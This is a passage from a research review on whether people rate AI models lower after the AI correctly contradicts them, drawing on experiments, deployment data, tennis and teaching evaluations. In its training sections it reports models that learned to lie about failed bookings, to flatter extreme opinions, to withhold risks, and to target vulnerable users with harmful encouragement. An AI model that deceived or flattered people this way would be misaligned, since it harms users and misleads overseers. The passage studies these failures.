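No published experiment appears to vary both whether the AI agrees with people and whether it is correct, and then ask them to rate its answer after a delay. Existing methods would allow such an experiment.

Participants would first commit to a view about something that matters to them, such as the value of their own car or the mark an essay will receive. The AI would then agree or disagree at random. Researchers can't randomize who turns out to be right, but among people whose first view proves wrong, chance alone would have decided whether the AI correctly contradicted them or wrongly agreed. Comparing these two groups would test for an outright penalty. Because the AI would sometimes argue for a false answer, the researchers would need participants' consent to possible deception and would have to explain it afterwards, as Jones and colleagues did.

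For quiz questions with known answers, researchers could assign all four cases at random by picking one of each participant's confident answers, right or wrong, and then choosing whether the AI agrees with it. They could also randomly choose whether the participant's first or revised answer counts for a cash prize. Some people who accepted a correct warning would then still be scored on their wrong first answer, which would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of having been stubborn.

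Everyone would need to learn the outcome, including people who followed the AI's advice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for short tasks. After each question, participants see their own answer if they gave one, the AI's answer and the correct answer, and then rate their trust in the AI again. Before the task, they also say how accurate they would consider the AI if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Researchers could adapt this by asking people in advance how they would rate an AI that correctly contradicted them, and then comparing those predictions with their actual ratings.

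That study also compares people's opinions with a simple mathematical standard. Someone who thinks the AI is 70% accurate, about as firmly as if they had seen it get seven of ten questions right, should raise their estimate to 8/11 (73%) after one more right answer or lower it to 7/11 (64%) after a wrong one. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the AI agreed with them. As the memory test suggests, though, a fair standard may also have to account for each question's difficulty.

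Uninvolved raters would read the same conversations, learn the same outcomes and rate the same answers, but the AI would have contradicted someone else's opinion. The table shows the main comparisons, using the scores that the user and the resentful rater would give in the used-car example.

| Comparison | What it measures | User | Resentful rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct contradiction minus wrong agreement | Outright penalty, if negative | 6 − 3 = +3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
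| Shortfall from the uninvolved rater on correct contradictions, after subtracting any shortfall on correct agreements | Reduced credit | (8 − 6) − (9 − 9) = 2 | (8 − 2) − (9 − 9) = 6 |

Experiments on this question should use real people as raters. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared people with an AI system playing a user. When an AI's position was correct, real users pushed back 19.3% of the time if it challenged their view and 7.2% if it endorsed their view. The simulated user's rates were closer together (21.1% and 16.2%), but it pushed back far more often when the AI's position was wrong. An experiment with simulated raters might therefore find little resentment of correct contradictions only because simulated raters respond more to accuracy than people do.

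The timing of the ratings matters because annoyance may fade and people may forget how sure they were. One group could rate the answer as soon as they learn the outcome, and another group several weeks later. Using separate groups would stop people from repeating their first score to be consistent. Both groups should see the original conversation again so that the later group doesn't have to rely on memory.

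The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number needed in each:

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, $n$ is about 390 people per group. That difference is half a point on a ten-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of 2.5. For a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, $n$ is about 63.

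With four cases, two kinds of rater and two rating times, the study would have 16 groups and about 6,240 people, or about 390 in each group. Detecting reduced credit takes about 780 people per group, twice as many as detecting an outright penalty, because its measure combines four averages instead of two. Pooling the immediate and delayed ratings would provide that many. Testing only for an outright penalty would take about 1,560 people, because it needs only the users whose first view was wrong, with two groups rating immediately and two rating later.

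## Evidence from deployed chatbots, tennis umpires and course evaluations

Participants in experiments usually have little at stake. Someone messaging an ex-partner or making a line call in front of a full stadium has more, and may be quicker to resent a correction. But outside the laboratory, researchers don't control who is contradicted or who turns out to be right. None of the field studies here asked people to rate an AI that had correctly contradicted them, though each covers part of that situation.

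| Setting | What people did | Had anyone contradicted them? | Did they know the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Seldom in the conversations studied | Only a few, who reported back |
| Tennis | Made more line calls | Yes, a machine did so in public | Yes, almost at once |
| University courses | Rated their teachers | No, though some teachers demanded more work | No, because the later courses had not begun |

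### Claude users who regretted its advice

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might undermine people's judgment. Claude might confirm a false belief, such as a user's suspicion that a neighbour is spying on them. It might give a moral verdict, such as calling the user's partner toxic, or take over a personal decision by writing a message that the user sends unchanged. The researchers call this risk "disempowerment potential". Severe cases were rare, and the most common severe type, confirming a false belief, occurred in about one in 1,300 of the 1.5 million conversations sampled from one week in December 2025.

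The researchers also examined 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of the ratings, 79.8% were positive. The share was higher for conversations in which an AI classifier found a moderate or severe risk, whether the risk concerned beliefs, moral judgments or decisions. This fits the laboratory finding that people prefer supportive AI before they know the truth, since Claude most often distorted beliefs by endorsing what the user already thought.

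Some users acted on what Claude had told them and then came back to the conversation. They had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it immediately. These conversations received positive ratings much less often than average. Positive ratings were also less common when users showed signs of having adopted a moral judgment that was not really their own.

This is the closest the chatbot data come to a hindsight rating. It suggests that people would also give false reassurance (*b* in the used-car example) a low score, which makes an outright penalty for a correct warning less likely.

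However, the ratings are low partly because of how the researchers identified these conversations. The classifier often recognized bad outcomes by users' expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Users who sent a drafted message and were happy with the result would not have counted. Some users also said they should have listened to their own intuition, which suggests that Claude had steered them away from a correct view. Those cases are closer to wrong contradiction (*d*) than to wrong agreement.

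Users who had come to believe something false gave more positive ratings than average, even after apparently acting on the belief. Some had lost money or damaged relationships, but most still thought they were right. Ratings collected later therefore don't always reflect hindsight. If the car buyer decides that the mechanic is lying about the gearbox, a new rating six months later will mostly reflect the original mistake.

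### Who clicks the thumbs

Anthropic warns that people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and that they probably rate the best and worst conversations more often than ordinary ones. If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to leave a rating, a 79.8% positive share would mean that 79.8% of users were satisfied. The share of satisfied users would be 89% if dissatisfied users were twice as likely to leave a rating, and 66% if satisfied users were twice as likely.

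Hindsight ratings could suffer even more from this problem. A buyer whom the AI wrongly reassured has a reason to return and complain, but one who ignored a correct warning might prefer not to reopen a conversation that shows their mistake. Thumbs data could then contain many negative ratings of false reassurance and very few ratings of correct warnings, and those few would come from users unusually willing to admit they had been wrong.

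Changes over time may also explain some of the preference for risky conversations. The share of positive ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and risky conversations became more common over roughly the same period. More of them therefore came from months when ratings were higher overall. Sharma and colleagues compared them with a single average for the whole period (79.8%), so timing alone could produce a gap of up to 3.9 percentage points. The researchers also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply.

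Even if users do prefer such conversations, a reward model won't necessarily learn that preference. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

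### Early approval and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows what can happen when a developer gives users' immediate reactions more influence. OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). It later added that the update's changes, including the new reward for thumbs-up ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

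An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). At 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, so the model learns to flatter even though the raters' judgments haven't changed.

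Users' approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision.

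The episode is evidence about foresight ratings, since most users who click a thumb have just read the answer. It can't show how much damage the thumbs data did, because the update also changed other things, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In May 2025 it announced remedies, mainly better testing before release, including tests for sycophancy, and a commitment to block a release over behaviour problems even if users like the model. The remedies did not include asking users to rate answers again later.

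### Umpires overruled by a machine

Tennis umpires learn the truth much faster than chatbot users do. Hawk-Eye is a camera system that calculates where a ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. From 2006, players at top tournaments could use it to challenge a limited number of line calls. A large screen showed the result to the players, officials and crowd, and the result overrode the umpire's call.

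Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, studied how Hawk-Eye challenges changed umpires' decisions. A later revision of the paper compares 109 men's singles matches in which Hawk-Eye only recorded where balls landed with 589 in which players could also challenge calls. The table shows how many mistakes umpires made, before any correction, per 100 balls that landed within 10 centimetres of a line.

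| Umpire's mistake | Without challenges | With challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Called in, but landed out | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Called out, but landed in | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 |

Umpires called close balls "in" more often when players could challenge the calls. For balls within 2 centimetres of the line, the rate was 49.0% with challenges and 42.8% without, after statistical adjustment. This may be because a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct than a wrong "in" call. It stops the rally, so after a successful challenge the umpire has to either give the challenger the point or have the players start it again, and both choices can cause an argument.

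Umpires made fewer mistakes overall, but the decrease was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the matches. On serves that landed within 2 centimetres of the line, their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

The researchers also found that after Hawk-Eye overturned a call, umpires shifted away from the kind of mistake it had corrected. After an overturned "out" call, they became more likely to call close balls in for the rest of the match. This shift was 11.5 percentage points larger than after a challenge that upheld an "out" call. After an overturned "in" call, they became more likely to call close balls out. This shift was 6.7 points larger than after an upheld "in" call, though the evidence for this difference is weaker.

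In the first version of the paper, Almog and colleagues estimated the psychological burden of such corrections using a mathematical model in which umpires have limited attention and choose which mistakes to work hardest to avoid. The model implied that umpires cared twice as much about wrongly calling a ball out once challenges began. The researchers interpreted this as the effect of shame and similar discomfort at being overruled.

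The revised paper leaves this estimate out of its main text and says the study can't separate embarrassment from other causes. Umpires may have learned from Hawk-Eye where balls really land, worried about their reputations, or wanted to avoid arguments about replays. Tournaments also introduced challenges at roughly the same time, so other changes in tennis could have contributed. Among tournaments with data from both before and after challenges were introduced, the shift in mistakes around the line was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant.

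Umpires do not rate Hawk-Eye, so these results only show how they changed their own decisions. An umpire could resent the machine and still adapt to it, much as people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments apologized after reading criticism from an AI that they rated lower. A chatbot user can also ignore the AI or give it a thumbs-down, whereas an umpire must accept Hawk-Eye's ruling. Finally, up to ten officials work on a match and the records don't identify which one made each call, so the official who adapted may not have been the one Hawk-Eye overruled.

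The study does suggest that people change their first answer when they expect a machine to check it. A user who knows that an AI will look for faults in a plan might present it more tentatively. The user would then have less of a contradiction to resent, but the conversation would also show less clearly what they originally believed.

### Teachers whose value appears later

University courses have a much longer delay between the rating and the outcome. Students rate a teacher at the end of a course, but may not find out how well the course prepared them until they take a harder one.

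Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigned students to teachers at random and gave everyone taking the same course the same syllabus and exams. Students had to take later courses that built on the first, even if they had disliked the first one. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how much each introductory calculus teacher improved students' results in calculus and in subjects such as aeronautics.

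They then ranked the teachers by these two measures and by students' ratings of their effectiveness. Teachers whose students did better in calculus tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.36), but teachers who prepared students better for later courses tended to get lower ratings (−0.31). The teacher who ranked last for students' later results had the sixth-best ratings.

These correlations are modest, and so are the benefits that students failed to reward. A teacher who was one standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses raised their results in those courses by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Carrell and West suggest that the low-rated teachers may have given students a deeper understanding, but also that students with disappointing calculus grades may have worked harder afterwards to make up for them, in which case the low-rated teachers may not have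 taught better.

*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Italy, which had also assigned students to teachers at random. Teachers whose students did better in later courses received lower ratings. In a 2011 draft, Braga and colleagues estimated that the difference between the best and worst teachers amounted to about 23% of a standard deviation in later exam grades. Based on graduates' starting salaries, they valued this difference at about 14 euros a month.

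The draft attributes the low ratings to the effort that good teachers demand. In its model, students rate a course by how they feel about it at the time, which depends on what they have gained and how hard they had to work. The invented numbers below show how a demanding teacher could score lower than an easier one at first and higher later.

| | Demanding teacher | Easy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit by the end of the course | 6 | 6 |
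| Cost of the effort | 5 | 2 |
| **Rating at the end of the course** | **1** | **4** |
| Extra benefit in later courses | 4 | 0 |
| **Rating after the later courses** | **5** | **4** |

Two other findings in the draft support this explanation. Ratings matched teachers' real effectiveness more closely in classes with more high-ability students, who presumably found the work less of a burden. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days. One day's weather is unrelated to the quality of a whole term's teaching, so the students' mood must have affected their ratings. Similarly, a car buyer may rate an AI lower on the day the repair bill arrives than a month later, whatever the AI said about the gearbox.

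Neither study is evidence of a penalty for being right. The students gave their ratings before taking the later courses, so they didn't know which teachers had helped them most. The teachers had also asked for more work rather than contradicted a belief. They were more like an AI whose warning annoys the buyer before anyone has looked at the gearbox.

Ratings by alumni would be closer to hindsight ratings, because graduates have taken the later courses and perhaps used the material at work. A study could measure how much each teacher's rating changes between the end of the course and some years after graduation. If people give credit once they have seen the benefits, teachers who improved their students' later results should gain more than those who did not. Checking only whether students and alumni prefer the same teachers would not be enough. If they do, the reason could be that graduates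 remember how they felt at the time, or never connected a good grade in aeronautics with their calculus teacher.

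## Training experiments that use ratings given after the outcome

To train a model on hindsight ratings, developers need outcomes that arrive quickly or a way to simulate slow ones. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes in their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), published in *Findings of ACL 2026*. Chatbots trained this way gave much better shopping advice than chatbots trained on immediate ratings. But a language model gave the training ratings, and none of the customers had an opinion for the AI to contradict.

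### How RLHS works

Immediate ratings let a chatbot earn a high score by making customers too optimistic. RLHS removes this reward in four steps:

1. A customer asks the chatbot about some products, then buys one or leaves.
2. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates the result, such as whether the new television has the resolution the customer needed.
3. A rater sees this result along with the conversation, and chooses which of two chatbots gave better service.
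4. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, either through a reward model or directly.

The chatbot can influence what the customer buys, but not what the simulation reveals about the product. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating estimate different averages:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $U(s)$ is the benefit the customer can expect in that state, $b$ is what the customer believes after the conversation, and $w$ is the world model's estimate. Suppose a television is worth +1 to the customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and the world model puts the chance of 8K at 40%. If the customer also believes 40% after the conversation, the foresight value is −0.2. If the chatbot raises that belief to 90%, the foresight value rises to 0.8, but the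 hindsight value is still −0.2. Exaggerating doesn't raise the hindsight value even if the 40% estimate is wrong, as long as the chatbot's claims don't affect the estimate.

### What the theory assumes about raters

Raters may also need to see far enough ahead. A television might work well for a month and then break down. Liang and colleagues proved that the choices of a rater who sees $N$ steps into the future get closer to ideal choices as $N$ grows. If one answer's total benefit exceeds another's by $\Delta$, the probability that the rater prefers it lies between the two values of

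$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\Delta \pm \varepsilon)}}, \qquad \text{where } \varepsilon = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the rater picks the more beneficial answer, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The largest and smallest possible benefits in one step are $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$. If these differ by 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the possible error $\varepsilon$ is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

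The proof assumes that raters make random mistakes but otherwise care only about benefit. This rules out the bias in question here. Suppose raters also deduct $\delta$ from any answer that contradicted them. Even with unlimited hindsight, they would then prefer a correct contradiction to a wrong agreement with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\Delta - \delta)}}$$

When raters see further ahead, $\varepsilon$ shrinks but $\delta$ does not change. With $\beta = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$, raters would choose the correct contradiction 73% of the time if they deducted nothing, 62% if they deducted 0.5, and only 38% if they deducted 1.5, which is an outright penalty.

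### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues mainly tested RLHS in a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see every product's price and eight features, but customers had to ask about the features. The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose between chatbots. It produced 10,000 comparisons for training.

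The researchers measured a customer's true benefit separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

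The table shows average results for Llama-2-7B trained with either Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a reward model. Satisfaction is scored from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Ratings used in training | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
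| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers of the chatbots trained on immediate ratings were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have done better by buying nothing. Training on hindsight ratings made the true benefit positive with both algorithms. With PPO, the benefit was still 0.12 when the much weaker Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes, which supports the argument that the simulation needn't be very accurate. Liang and colleagues found the same general pattern when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

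Training on hindsight ratings did not make the chatbots fully honest. In one conversation, a customer wanted an affordable dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained this way recommended one for $950 and didn't mention that another, for $770, also had adjustable racks. In this version of the training, raters received outcome information that did not cover all the other products, so they could easily miss such an omission.

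Some of the benefits carried over to tasks unrelated to shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, Llama-3-8B's average score for avoiding false statements rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training but fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. The improvement in sycophancy was smaller. The model's score for how much its answers shift with the user's preferences, where lower is better, fell from 0.685 to 0.667 after hindsight training but rose to 0.700 after training on immediate ratings.

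Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people in the United States. Each person used one version, assigned at random, to shop for an imaginary product with a given requirement. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

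| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they learned the outcome. This is strong evidence that people lower their ratings of an AI once they discover its good news was false. In the used-car example, it suggests the false reassurance would lose much of its appeal after the gearbox failed.

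The experiment can't show what would happen to the score for the correct warning, because customers had no opinion about which product was suitable. Asking them to guess before the conversation would have given the chatbot something to contradict. Customers who bought nothing also learned nothing new before their second rating, so if an honest answer had saved them from a bad purchase, they had no new reason to rate it higher.

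### Whether a simulated rater would protect its pride

RLHS would be a poor test of resentment even if the simulated customers had held opinions, because Llama-3.1-70B supplied the training ratings. Liang and colleagues did check the model against people, by having 30 people compare two chatbots in each of ten scenarios. The majority made the same choice as the model every time, but ten matches out of ten are statistically compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%. Also, even if 12 of the 30 people had marked a chatbot down out of pride, the other 18 could still have produced a match.

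Later evidence suggests that the answer depends on which language model simulates the rater. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* compares how often real and simulated users disputed an AI's reply or insisted on their own position. The simulated users continued the same real conversations.

| User | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% |
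| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude figures come from a sample of about 200 conversations, in which real people's rates were similar to those in the table. GPT-6 Luna, the simulated user described earlier, responded mainly to accuracy. It was no more likely to push back when the AI challenged its stated view than when the AI endorsed it, and it sometimes disputed the opinion it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a real user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the AI endorsed part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, but Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

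Training on Luna's ratings could therefore understate resentment, as could an experiment with simulated raters. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did react to being challenged, but they pushed back far more often than people generally do. Pushback is also a poor measure of pride, since someone may dispute an answer simply because they think it is wrong. None of these users, real or simulated, rated the AI after learning the truth.

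A developer could instruct a simulator to behave more like a person with an opinion. When Luna was told to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the AI agreed, the difference between its responses to challenges and to endorsements came close to the human one. But this was mostly because Luna stopped correcting its own side, and it still disputed most challenges it considered wrong. Similarly, if a developer told a simulated rater to resent correction, training would show the effect of that instruction, not how common such resentment is among people.

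Simulators also understate other kinds of resistance. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote what the customer might say next. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. When Chen told the simulator that it could lose interest or become impatient, it did so more often, but it also did so when playing too many of the customers who eventually bought. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. Real raters may therefore be harsher than simulated ones for reasons unrelated to pride.

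### When a later rating is still uninformed

Simulated ratings can also teach a model to deceive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket but received an error message that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another AI to filter out harmful conversations, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of travelling.

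In the task closest to contradiction, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones. The ratings were given before any outcome was known, and the questions often had no agreed answer, so the ratings can't show how people would treat an AI that proved to be right.

In another task, ratings given after an outcome can still be misleading. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic, but it illustrates the problem of a small $N$ in the RLHS theorem. A person who has just enjoyed a first cigarette doesn't yet know the most important outcome of the advice.

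Average ratings can hide this kind of learning. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded the AI for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognize these users from what they wrote and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while responding appropriately to the others. If only a few users rated correct contradictions poorly, a model might likewise learn to stop contradicting those users while still contradicting others.

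Raters also need to be able to see the outcome. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on conversations that seemed successful, judging by simulated users' reactions. In an online shop, customers knew whether they had received the right product. The best version of the system could usually distinguish real approval from polite thanks for trying. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, compared with 63 for models trained on true outcomes. By day 60, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22.

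In a customer service test, customers couldn't see whether the AI had changed their booking or order correctly. They often thanked it anyway, and 80% of the conversations chosen for training were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so false thanks can't explain the whole decline. Kongsilp concludes that developers should trust users' verdicts only when they can check the result. When an AI correctly contradicts users, they must therefore actually learn that it was right, not just have time to find out.

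### Learning from real users' reactions

Real conversations avoid the problems of simulated raters, but the next message usually arrives before any long-term outcome. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, treated a user's next message as a form of hindsight. They showed it to the model and calculated how this changed the probability of each word (strictly, each word or part of a word) in the model's earlier answer:

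$$A_i = \ln \frac{P(\text{word } i \mid \text{conversation and next message})}{P(\text{word } i \mid \text{conversation})}$$

Training then makes words with a positive $A_i$ more likely and words with a negative one less likely. If seeing the next message lowers a word's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, $A_i$ is −1.6. The researchers trained models on 14,000 real ChatGPT conversations. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, improved on every main test. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow instructions, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%.

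A user who runs some code and reports an error is describing a real outcome, but a car buyer who replies that the gearbox is fine is only repeating the mistaken opinion that the AI contradicted. The model might then assign a lower probability to its own warning and learn not to give it, unless it recognizes that the buyer is wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' messages could reward misleading or evasive answers, but they did not measure what the model learned when users rejected correct ones.

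*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used users' messages more directly. In a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, 26.5% of user messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise. The researchers had a model rewrite the criticized answers using the feedback, then trained it to prefer the new versions. If a user had objected to a correct contradiction, this method could treat the correct answer as the worse one.

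Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that scored lower than the original on a reward model. But the scores depended partly on a summary of each user's preferences, so the filter might not preserve an answer that the user didn't want to hear. Personalization and instruction-following improved in their tests, but they did not test this case.

Developers do not need raters when events settle a question. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a model to predict events and scoring its predictions by whether the events happen, so a rater's pride cannot affect the score. This method does not work for most requests for advice, because no later event settles which answer was right.

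Code falls somewhere in between, because users can often test it soon after receiving it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on signs of users' satisfaction, including whether they keep its edits. Feedback arrives within an hour, and Cursor can release an improved model as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, users of the model trained this way kept its edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

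A kept edit is better evidence of correctness than a thumbs-up given before anyone has run the code. But programmers may delete a correct edit because they prefer their own approach, and Cursor does not report how often this happens. The model also learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, until Cursor changed the reward. An AI that lost points for unwelcome corrections might similarly learn to ask questions instead of correcting people.

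Jackson and colleagues expect that coding agents will work for hours between messages, so users will judge finished results instead of single edits. If Cursor also recorded cases where an agent argued against a user's plan and tests later supported the agent, it could compare those users' reactions with those of users whose agents went along with a faulty plan.

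## What biased hindsight ratings would teach a model, and ways to correct them

A rater's pride matters to a developer only if it changes what the trained model does. Whether it does depends on how much raters mark down correct contradictions and on the probability the AI assigns to the user being wrong. Simple algebra shows when an AI trained to earn high ratings would contradict a user rather than keep quiet.

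### When contradicting a user pays

Suppose the AI puts the probability that the user is wrong at $q$. In the notation of the used-car example, contradicting the user earns *c* if the user is wrong and *d* if the user is right. Agreeing earns *b* if the user is wrong and *a* if the user is right. The average scores are

$$\text{contradict: } qc + (1-q)d \qquad\qquad \text{agree: } qb + (1-q)a$$

If *a* is higher than *d* and *c* is higher than *b*, contradicting earns more when

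$$q > \frac{a-d}{(a-d)+(c-b)}$$

The table shows how this threshold changes with *c* when the AI earns 5 for being right when it agrees and 1 for being wrong, whether it agrees or disagrees. The last two columns assume that the AI's estimates of $q$ are accurate and spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

| Score for a correct contradiction (*c*) | AI contradicts when *q* is above | Mistaken users it corrects | Correct users it contradicts |
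|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 80% | 36% | 4% |
| 1 or less | Never | 0% | 0% |

Reduced credit makes the AI withhold warnings when it is less sure. If *c* is 2, an AI that is 75% sure the gearbox is failing will say the car is sound, but one that is 95% sure will still warn the buyer. The AI withholds the warning at every level of confidence only when *c* is equal to or less than *b*.

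Forgiving false reassurance does the same damage as resenting a correct warning, because only the difference between *c* and *b* matters. A buyer who gives the warning a full 5 but the false reassurance a 3, because "nobody could have known", also raises the threshold to 67%.

### When raters compare two answers

A comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not by how much. Suppose users see the correct warning and the false reassurance side by side after the gearbox fails, and always pick the one they would score higher. The warning then wins whether they would have given it a 2 or a 5, and the threshold returns to 50%. But if users would score the warning below the reassurance, the reassurance wins every time, and the penalty does as much harm as before.

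Real raters are less consistent. If their choices follow the formula that reward models use, they will pick a warning worth 2 over a reassurance worth 1 only 73% of the time. A reward model trained on many similar cases, without knowing which cars were faulty, will then favour contradiction when $q$ is above 68%. That is still better than the 80% threshold for direct scores. But users normally receive only one answer, so the developer would have to write the other one for them to compare.

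Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealized form of RLHF in which the probability of an answer grows exponentially with its reward. If all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all contradicting answers earn another, then

$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds} \times e^{k\Delta}$$

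where $\Delta$ is the extra reward for agreeing and $k$ is the strength of the training. Suppose raters prefer agreement 56% of the time, which makes $\Delta$ about 0.24, and the AI initially agrees half the time. With $k = 1$, it will agree 56% of the time after training. With $k = 10$, it will agree 92% of the time. An AI that wrongly agreed only once in a thousand answers would reach about 1% with the same strong training, so a model that is already sure of its facts is harder to corrupt.

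Shapira and colleagues also showed that a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose raters choose the correct answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but choose the agreeing answer 99% of the time in the tenth. Raters then choose the correct answer in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds, which determine the reward gap, slightly favour agreement.

The researchers measured how common such gaps are using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. Public reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring reply from a batch, larger batches led to more wrong agreement on these questions and less on the others. This experiment did not use hindsight ratings, but a reward model trained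 on them could have the same uneven pattern.

### When nobody sees the harm avoided

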